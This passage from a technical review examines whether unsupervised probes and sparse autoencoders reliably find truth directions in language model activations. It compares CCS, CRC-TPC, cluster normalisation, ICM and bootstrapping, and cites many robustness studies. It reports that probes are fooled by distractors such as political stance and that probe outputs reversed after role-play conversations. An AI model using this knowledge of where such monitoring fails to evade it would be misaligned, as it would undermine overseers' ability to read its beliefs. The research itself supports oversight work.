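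If random characters moved the output from 0.50 to 0.60 in the example above, E1 would be 0.5. E3 is based on the view that a model should accept what the text states, and E4 on the opposite view, that it should rely on its own judgment of the premise. No probe can score zero on both, so E1 and E2 are the clearer tests.

The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B, using the most accurate layer for each probe. Each cell lists accuracy, E1 and E2.

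| Dataset | Probe | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | CCR (no labels) | 63%, 1.04, 1.22 | 87%, 0.56, 0.67 |
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | 93%, 1.04, 0.90 | 96%, 0.52, 0.58 |
| EntailmentBank | Mass-mean | 89%, 0.68, 0.79 | 89%, 0.51, 0.61 |
| SNLI | CCR (no labels) | 63%, 0.96, 1.17 | 88%, 0.54, 0.79 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression | 84%, 0.99, 1.11 | 94%, 0.57, 0.72 |
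| SNLI | Mass-mean | 80%, 0.99, 1.10 | 92%, 0.53, 0.73 |

When probes are trained without premises, labels raise accuracy by 17 to 30 points but don't reliably make the probe ignore irrelevant text. On EntailmentBank, CCR and logistic regression, which uses labels, both have an E1 of 1.04, so random characters move their outputs about as much as the real premise does. A supporting premise raises logistic regression's average output from 0.50 to 0.78, but CCR's only from 0.49 to 0.55, so random characters may also move logistic regression's output more in absolute terms.

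Training on texts with premises lowers E1 and E2 for every probe and closes much of the accuracy gap between CCR and the labelled probes. For this problem, the kind of text in the training set seems to matter more than whether it has labels. Even after this training, irrelevant text has at least half as much effect as the real premise.

Some sensitivity to context is desirable, because a relevant premise should change how plausible a hypothesis is, but it makes a probe's output harder to interpret as a fixed belief. On EntailmentBank, Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama-2-7B where probes were both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so a researcher can't just pick a layer that shows what the model represented before it read the context.

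The directions still seem to affect how the model processes text. Shifting the activations of the premises along these directions in Llama-2-13B changed the output for the hypothesis as expected, by up to about ten percentage points. The directions from CCR and mass-mean probing had more effect than the one from logistic regression, even though logistic regression was the most accurate classifier.

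### After a long conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes tests of frozen probes on Gemma 3 27B, a model Google released in 2025. The researchers replayed scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one script, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers then tested probes on general factual questions and on questions related to the conversation.

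The model itself answered 95% of the general questions correctly after either conversation, down from 99% before. But its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, and from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness.

The labelled probe's results were similar. It still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed them on questions related to the conversation. The researchers had tried to prevent this by adding "opposite day" prompts, which tell the model to give the opposite of the real answer, to the training set. These prompts forced the probe to learn a direction that didn't merely follow the model's behaviour, but the direction still reversed after the conversations.

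CCS did worse. The researchers trained it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that scored at least 90% on general questions without a conversation. After a conversation, many of these probes scored below chance even on general questions. The model's own answers were more accurate than CCS here, although CCS was far more accurate than the model's answers in the UnifiedQA experiment.

The reversals on related questions are harder to interpret because there is no agreed answer to whether a model is conscious, although the chakra questions are less ambiguous. The researchers think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the labelled probe's output switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories presented as fiction had much less effect. If the model is playing a believer in chakras, the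 probe may be detecting which answer fits that role.

The researchers tested only a few conversations, so it isn't clear how common these reversals are. They found clear reversals in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but little change in the 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may not be more stable.

### New wordings and new subjects

Several larger studies have tested probes on changed texts, but mostly probes trained with labels. These studies help identify what labels can't fix, but they don't directly test how CCS or CRC-TPC would perform.

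In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on labelled data to predict whether a model's own output was correct. They made the training data progressively less similar to the test data and scored each probe on how well it ranked outputs by reliability, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows results on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, using a small neural network probe that follows Azaria and Mitchell's method.

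| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on last layer | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some on the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The method in the last column uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer. It needs no training, so its score doesn't depend on the training data, and it beats both probes whenever they are trained on other data. It is unsupervised but doesn't read activations, so its success isn't evidence for CCS. It fails on long answers, where it scores about zero. On those answers, the labelled probes are close to chance outside their training data.

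A design choice that barely changes a probe's score on its training dataset can change its score on new data a lot, so results on the training dataset may not show which design is better. Averaged over two models, the scores on the training dataset were 0.57 for a probe that read only the last token of the answer and 0.58 for one that averaged all the answer's tokens. On a different task, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25.

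Stacey and colleagues also found that probes could do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but how they encoded it seemed to change between datasets. Labels from the new dataset can then help where labels from the old one may not.

Smaller changes can also alter a probe's classifications. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a question. Only one uses the model's hidden activations, and it needs labels. The other five use token probabilities or the model's responses to further prompts. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, inserting extra spaces into the questions changed the activation-based method's classification of 20% to 25% of them, and adding one worked example changed its classification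 of 37% to 44%.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A changed verdict may be correct if the altered prompt also changes the model's answer, as shuffling the answer options often did. This explanation is weaker for the extra spaces, because the model gave the same answer 85% to 95% of the time on questions that the method judged it to know both before and after the change.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the problem lies in the probe or in the activations. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or machine translation, then used labels to train new probes on the altered statements and tested them on other altered statements. Because the probes were retrained, a direction learned from the original statements can't explain any loss of accuracy.

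On simple statements, the linear and non-linear probes of Llama 3.1 8B both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as the wording became less probable to the model. The same decline appeared in most of the models tested and was steepest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. The probes lost accuracy at a similar rate even on questions that a model answered correctly in their original form.

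Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations themselves are brittle. The results fit that conclusion, but heavy typos may simply make a statement harder to understand, and machine translation can change its meaning. Unlike the other changes, negation barely affected the non-linear probe, which again suggests that the failures in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* came from the trained probes.

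### What labels fix

Labels are most useful for stopping a probe from choosing the wrong feature during training. In an experiment on Mistral 7B, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* replaced a single prompt wording with a random mixture of ten or more, in both training and testing. The share of the gap recovered fell from 0.67 to −0.01 for CCS and from 0.59 to 0.06 for CRC-TPC, but only from 0.87 to 0.83 for logistic regression on the same contrast pairs. The activations still contained the information, but the unsupervised methods no longer found it.

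Labels can't resolve an ambiguity in the training texts. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a labelled probe might learn to detect either one. In the middle layers, labelled probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's questions. In later layers, some tracked the model's output instead. This is a small version of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, two different reporters that fit the same labels.

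The unsupervised probes CCS and CRC-TPC have an advantage here. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, they rarely switched to tracking the output, and their scores on Alice's easy questions predicted their scores on Bob's hard ones well. Labelled probes with similar scores on Alice's questions varied much more on Bob's. However, the unsupervised probes often scored low to begin with, and a researcher needs labels to measure those scores.

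Labels on old texts also don't protect a probe when new texts change the activations. The labelled probes reversed on DeBERTa and on the chakra questions, and von Klinski and colleagues report that a labelled probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chat settings. Labelling some of the new texts and retraining would often help, unless the model no longer separates true from false clearly. But researchers can't get those labels for questions that nobody can answer.

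## Can unsupervised probes be made less sensitive?

Researchers have removed some of the sensitivity. Clustering the texts before training can stop a probe from tracking a random word in them, and calculating the direction in closed form gives the same result every time, regardless of the random seed. Neither method guarantees that the direction represents truth. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a newer method that searches for labels instead of a direction, performed nearly as well as training on correct labels in standard tests. However, its results have been hard to reproduce, and a similar method that needs less computation sorted political claims by stance even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

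### Removing distractors before training

Ordinary normalisation leaves the effect of a random word in place because it averages over all the "positive" texts at once, both those that end in "Banana" and those that end in "Shed". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes to sort the texts into groups first, without any information about what the groups should be. The researcher takes four steps:

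1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages. The paper uses HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

The made-up model from the section on causes shows why this can work. Each activation there holds four numbers, (c·s, e·d, a·st, b·sd), which stand for the answer word, the random word, truth, and the combination of the random word with the answer word. The two halves of a pair have opposite answer words, so averaging them cancels everything except the random word:

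pair average = (0, e·d, 0, 0)

Clustering these averages separates "Banana" from "Shed". Inside the "Banana" cluster, d is always +1, so the troublesome combination equals b for every "positive" text and −b for every "negative" one. Subtracting the averages now removes it, and the difference between the two halves contains only truth:

difference = (0, 0, 2at, 0)

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, fitting 50 probes per condition to activations from layer 24. They clustered only the training texts and used ordinary normalisation on the test texts, because a probe that needed the original clusters couldn't be applied to new data. The first four rows of the table use film reviews, and the last four use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, with two of the wordings Farquhar and colleagues had compared. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

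| Prompt | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Normalised within clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word added | CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion stated | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion stated | CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Default wording | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Default wording | CRC-TPC | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Professor wording | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |
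| Professor wording | CRC-TPC | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The improvement in the random-word test is real, and it mostly held across five other models and several layers. The gains were smaller when Alice stated her opinion, and clustering made CCS worse on Phi-2. On Mistral-7B, most of the ordinary CCS probes scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion, so the rest must have found something else. Clustering helped in those cases too.

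Clustering does not make probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They still score 10 to 13 points higher with the professor's instruction than with the default prompt. The researchers expected this, because no distractor separates the texts within either version of the prompt. They think the gap arises because the wording changes the quality of the knowledge that the model applies to the question.

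They also tried to repeat the experiment in which Alice avoids the word "company", but the probe did not fail this time. CRC-TPC scored 100% even with ordinary normalisation, although Mistral-7B's own accuracy on the company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice's habit. The researchers suspect that Alice's implied opinion is less prominent in a 7-billion-parameter model than in Chinchilla-70B. They may be right, but the fix remains untested on the most realistic of the original distractors.

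The method also assumes that the average of each pair contains no information about the correct answer, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* acknowledges. This assumption may fail in just the cases of interest. Both halves of a pair contain the same film review, and a model that has worked out the review's sentiment may represent it in both. Clustering could then put the favourable reviews in one group and the unfavourable ones in another. Within the favourable group, every text that ends in "positive" is true, so subtracting the group's average would remove truth along with the answer word. This risk might be greater the better a model knows the answer before it reads the proposed one, though the gains on Mistral-7B suggest that it wasn't a serious problem there.

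In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on their grade-school mathematics problems, in which a professor endorses one of two solutions at random. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or principal component analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers don't explain why. It may be because the professor names a different number in each problem, so the texts don't fall into a few tight groups as they do when half of them end in the same word.

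### Changing what the probe rewards

Another approach changes the objective rather than the activations. In 2024, Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed VINC. According to Schouten and Bloem, it splits CRC-TPC's objective into separate terms and adds one for paraphrase invariance and an optional one that uses labels. A paraphrase-invariance term favours directions that give similar results for different wordings of the same question. Like CRC-TPC, VINC has a closed-form solution, so it has no random start.

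This targets the failure of CCS and CRC-TPC on mixed wordings. It should also penalise a probe for tracking a random word, if the researcher puts different words in different paraphrases of a question. It can't penalise a probe for tracking a distractor that stays the same across paraphrases. For example, rewording a political claim changes neither its accuracy nor its stance, and Alice's opinion is the same in every version of a prompt that reports it.

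Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one based on midpoints and displacements. The midpoint of a pair is halfway between its two activations, and the displacement is the difference between them. If the two activations project to 3 and −3 along some direction, their midpoint projects to 0 and their displacement to 6, so the direction separates them well and treats them symmetrically. If they project to 5 and 4, the midpoint projects to 4.5 and the displacement to only 1. A good direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to the midpoints and aligned with the displacements. The new loss trades off these two angles directly, whereas CCS does so through probabilities.

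The change makes the objective easier to understand, but Schouten and Bloem object that it still favours directions with high variance. The "Banana" example illustrates their point. The displacement of a typical pair was 2 along the truth direction and 2.4 along the distractor direction, so it makes an angle of 50 degrees with truth and 40 degrees with the distractor. Both directions are perpendicular to the midpoint, so an objective that favours smaller angles to the displacement will favour the distractor.

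### Solving for the direction without a random start

Schouten and Bloem's own proposal measures how strongly the two halves of each pair oppose each other *relative* to how much the activations vary anyway. Let X⁺ be a matrix with one row per question, holding the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts, and let X⁻ hold those of the "No" texts in the same order. For a direction w of length one, the variance of all the activations along w is (leaving out the division by the number of questions):

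wᵀ[(X⁺)ᵀX⁺ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁻]w

The variance of the differences between the halves is:

wᵀ(X⁺ − X⁻)ᵀ(X⁺ − X⁻)w = wᵀ[(X⁺)ᵀX⁺ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁻ − (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ − (X⁻)ᵀX⁺]w

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the terms that involve only one half, and leaves:

wᵀMw, where M = −[(X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺]

The best direction is the one that makes wᵀMw as large as possible. Because M is symmetric, this is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue is the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The calculation doesn't use gradual training, so it has no random seed. Schouten and Bloem also started from the sums of the halves instead of their differences, looking for the direction where the variance shrinks most, and got the same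 eigenvectors in the opposite order.

If X and Y are again the projections of the two halves, the score is −2 × the average of XY, which is the last term of the variance that CRC-TPC maximises. Schouten and Bloem drop the other two terms, which grow with the variation in each half whether or not the halves oppose each other. They also tried a version that divides the variance of the differences by the total variance instead of subtracting the total variance from it. The table compares the three scores on made-up features.

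| Feature | Projections of the two halves | CRC-TPC | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Always opposite, size 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant variation | Unrelated to each other, size 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Distractor | Always opposite, size 1.2 | 5.76 | 2.88 | 2 |

CRC-TPC would select the irrelevant variation because it has the largest variance. Both new versions exclude that variation, but the difference version then selects the distractor, and the ratio version can't distinguish the distractor from truth. If a distractor flips between the two halves as reliably as truth does, no comparison of the halves alone can show which one the researcher wants.

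The results on Llama-2-7B fit this pattern. At the full stop, CRC-TPC had dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while the difference version scored 99% on cities, 93% on comparisons and 93% on Amazon reviews. Wherever CCS is reliable, the new methods match it almost exactly.

On datasets where the seed matters, the new methods score between the best and worst CCS runs. On SNLI at the answer token, the difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%, a little below the median CCS run but far above the worst. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, where CCS also had a run near chance, the new methods scored 89% and 90%. A researcher without labels would probably accept a slightly lower score than the median run to avoid the bad ones. On COPA and RTE at the answer token, however, both versions scored between 50% and 53%, so the user gets a probe near chance every time.

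### Reading the eigenvalues

The calculation returns several directions with their eigenvalues, while CCS returns only one direction. If the contrast pairs differ in a single feature, the two halves of each pair should be strongly opposed along one direction but not along the others, so the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Two large eigenvalues suggest that the pairs differ in two ways. A gradual decline in the eigenvalues, as on SNLI, suggests that the data don't isolate any one feature.

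COPA, which has two large eigenvalues, is an example of how a researcher might use this. Each text gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and ends in "choice 1" or "choice 2". The table shows four of the questions from which Schouten and Bloem concluded that the first direction tracks sentiment. Each projection is in brackets.

| Event | Choice with the high projection | Choice with the low projection | More plausible choice |
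|---|---|---|---|
| A host served dinner to his guests | They went hungry (3.23) | They were gracious (−2.25) | Low |
| I finished a page of the book | I ripped out the next page (3.06) | I turned to the next page (−3.49) | Low |
| The smoke alarm went off | I burnt my dinner (3.06) | I lit a candle (−2.18) | High |
| A woman filed a restraining order against a man | He stalked her (3.32) | He called her (−2.48) | High |

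The more unpleasant choice has the high projection, whether or not it is the more plausible one. When neither choice is especially unpleasant, the projections are small. In one example, someone pushed the gas pedal, and the projections were 0.04 for the choice that the car accelerated and 0.33 for the choice that its door opened.

When one half of a contrast pair here names the unpleasant choice, the other names the pleasant one, so a probe can meet CCS's requirement that the halves be opposites by tracking sentiment instead of truth. This solution is exact but scores only 53%, because the unpleasant choice is correct about half the time.

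CRC-TPC's second component at the same token predicts the correct choice with 71% accuracy, close to the 70% for the second direction here. The model therefore represents something useful about plausibility, but the unsupervised methods rank it second.

A researcher could find the second direction without any labels by noticing that the first tracks sentiment and setting it aside. This is an advantage over CCS, which doesn't show that another candidate exists. But it depends on a person being able to read the extreme examples and see what they have in common. If people can't answer the questions, or have no name for the feature, reading the examples may reveal nothing. The researcher also has to decide whether the second direction tracks truth or is another distractor, and Schouten and Bloem used the correct answers to check this.

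Researchers can also use the method to look for several features deliberately. One experiment used four versions of each statement about a city, which named the right or wrong country and either included or left out "not". Solving for all the pairs together gave three perpendicular directions. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third detected the "not" itself. Researchers can therefore build the data so that a distractor gets its own direction, but only if they already suspect that distractor.

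### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives up on finding a direction. Its algorithm, ICM, doesn't read activations at all. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels is:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm shows the model all the examples but one, with their labels, and records the log probability that the model gives to the remaining example's label. It does this for every example and adds up the results. The total is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can infer from the examples. The constant α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts of the score.

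The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct, or saying both that response A is better than response B and that B is better than A. This part of the score mainly prevents a trivial solution in which every example has the label "true", which would make each label easy to predict from the rest.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with eight examples labelled at random. At each step, it picks an example, which may already have a label, and uses the model to find the most likely label given the other labels. It resolves any contradiction by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the change if the total score rises.

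If the score falls, the algorithm sometimes keeps the change anyway, so that it doesn't get stuck with early mistakes. It does so with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

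ICM also largely avoids the sign problem. Consider the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying". Their labels would be just as consistent if swapped, but a language model has learned what "harmless" means, so it assigns "true" a higher probability as the label for the second claim. A linear probe's output has no such connection to the word "true".

The table gives test accuracies in per cent after training Llama 3.1 models on each set of labels, with CCS for comparison.

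| Task | Supervised labels | ICM labels | CCS, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blog author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The supervised labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where each label is one person's opinion. Human annotators scored only 60% on the last task, which the researchers chose because language models outperform people at it. The comparison with CCS somewhat favors ICM, because ICM trains the model itself while CCS fits a single direction at one layer. Even so, these results are much better than those of earlier unsupervised methods.

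The random start mattered less than it does for CCS on hard datasets. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct them. Removing the check for contradictions also did only moderate harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. The researchers credit most of the success to mutual predictability. Similarly, the confidence loss in CCS turned out to matter more than the consistency loss that inspired the method.

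### Doubts about the new results

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. ICM's creators confirmed that the settings matched theirs. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the higher accuracy in both runs, but identifying the peak requires correct labels.

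On Alpaca and the mathematics task, methods much simpler than ICM did nearly as well as training on correct labels. One was to take the model's first guesses, remove the contradictions, and train on the rest. So these benchmarks may be too easy to show whether ICM's search adds anything.

TruthfulQA has a different problem. Its contradiction rule depended on which answers to a question shared the same *correct* label. If a question had several false answers and the model identified one as obviously false, the rule could force the right label onto all the others. Shrivastava and colleagues think this leak may explain part of ICM's high score.

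They also found that deleting the space at the end of ICM's prompts improved accuracy, slightly when the prompt held no examples and more when it held randomly labelled ones. Llama models normally attach a space to the start of the next word, so when a prompt already ends in one, the model tends to continue with a number. For example, it continued "The capital of France is " with a distance in kilometres.

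### What if another concept is easier to predict?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* states that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. The paper demonstrates this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing.

The failure is unsurprising, because no method could have inferred this preference. But labels based on the word "sun" are also consistent, and a 70-billion-parameter model could probably predict each one after seeing the rest. ICM's score, like the CCS loss, therefore has more than one good solution, and the search found labels closer to the model's usual concept of a good poem. This is harmless if the model's usual concept of a "true" claim is truth, but not if the most predictable concept is what people commonly believe,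 or which political side a claim favours.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried applying the idea to a probe by choosing a direction whose labels were mutually predictable from the activations. It performed about as well as CCS. They weren't surprised, because optimizing for predictability in this setting favors a wide gap between the two groups, much as the confidence loss does. Like CCS, such a probe probably tends to pick out prominent features.

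The direct test would be to run ICM on data where another feature competes strongly with truth. Canavan and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which needs less compute. The model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found that this gives labels about as accurate as ICM's. On the political claims in LIAR, bootstrapped labels followed political stance more than accuracy, as those from CCS and CRC-TPC had. On Civil Comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, and the competing feature was toxicity. Bootstrapping was the only method whose labels clearly followed the prompt instead of toxicity. Using the model's understanding of the prompt seems to help sometimes, but these experiments did not test ICM itself.

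The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. CCS learned to tell the two subjects apart. Bootstrapping judged the mathematics well, but *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, reports that it labelled all the politically liberal statements correct. Those labels are highly predictable, and the procedure does not flag them as mistaken.

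### Combining several probes

Combining many probes might still recover truth if it is a prominent feature but not the most prominent one. Canavan and colleagues summed the scores of up to 256 random directions or principal components. In one version, they added a new probe's score if the probe agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and subtracted it otherwise. In another, they weighted each probe by its performance on an easy task with known answers, comparing the sizes of two numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task got about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

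They also trained a single probe with the CCS loss on the hard texts and a supervised loss on the easy ones, hoping that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both this method and the easy-task weights require labels, but only ones that people can supply reliably.

The best fix differed from one dataset to the next. On LIAR, the combinations of principal components were the only methods that didn't favour political stance when the question was about accuracy. On Civil Comments, they failed to separate explicitness from toxicity, but bootstrapping succeeded. Rescaling the probes to have equal variance should have stopped the most prominent features from dominating, but it lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion.

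## Are sparse autoencoders sensitive in the same way?

Sparse autoencoders also depend on their random initialization and training texts, but they fail differently from CCS. CCS returns only one direction, so a probe that picks up a distractor can miss the truth direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder returns thousands and can include both. However, two training runs may disagree on more than half of those directions, and a researcher has to work out which, if any, represents the concept of interest.

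### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation h and gives every direction in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a copy of the activation, ĥ:

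z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of strengths, the network learns the weights W and b, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature. In the classic version, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the strengths)

The squared distance between h and ĥ measures the error in the copy. The sum of the strengths penalises the use of many features, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can copy the activation perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. With α at 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

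TopK autoencoders, a common newer type, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one for GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels or contrast pairs, and nothing in the training refers to truth or any other concept. To turn a feature into a detector, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active, describes what they have in common (often with a language model's help), and then checks whether the feature is active on new texts. *Position* (2025) distinguishes the feature, which is a number in the network, from the concept, which is a person's description of it and can be wrong even when the feature is real.

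### Do two runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on a middle layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one between the runs, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

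By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features. The threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so even shared features may point in noticeably different directions. After seven more runs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The share fell to 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Both the model and the dictionary size differ in that comparison, but larger dictionaries also overlapped less in tests on Pythia 160M alone. Allowing more active features also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

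Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger replication in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. Their matching rule is looser, because it compares only decoder directions and lets several features match the same one. The table shows some of their results for different types of autoencoder, all with 16,384 features.

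| Type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The classic type of sparse autoencoder is the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. Training the TopK version with 64 active features for longer didn't remove its instability. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

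The unstable features seem to matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the autoencoder's copy and to the model's predictions. These features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns.

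That is only partly reassuring for safety work, because a feature that rarely fires adds little to the average error even if it matters a lot when it does fire. Some features that appear in only one run also have clear meanings. One that Paulo and Belrose found responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

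### Can researchers predict or reduce the instability?

Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single run. They trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on Pythia-70m and counted a feature as stable if both other runs contained a match. The stable share was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features fired too rarely to analyse, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

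Lim and colleagues then predicted stability from six statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how strongly. With 64 active features, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose a direction.

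The matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so most of them seem to be the same detector. This makes it less likely that crowded features matched only because they might have more chances of resembling a feature in another run. The prediction also worked on GPT-2, with an AUROC of 0.77, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. With the original scaling, the AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

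These statistics, like the gap between eigenvalues in Schouten and Bloem's method, provide a warning without requiring labels for the concept itself. However, fitting the predictor still requires several runs on at least one model.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary autoencoder. Because the method favors features that recur across runs, it might discard a rare but important one.

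Some autoencoders appear more stable only because the ones being compared had the same random start. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better agreement between seeds when the encoder and decoder are tied more closely together, but attributes the gains of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to a shared start. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all began from the same seed, so agreement between them may partly reflect that seed.

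### Which texts go into the training?

An autoencoder can only learn directions that appear in the model's activations on its training texts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests this with refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Earlier work had found a single direction in the activations that represents refusal. An autoencoder trained on a small Qwen chat model's activations on web text could not reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable features. Its most refusal-related feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the original direction. Training on chat data instead gave a much better reconstruction.

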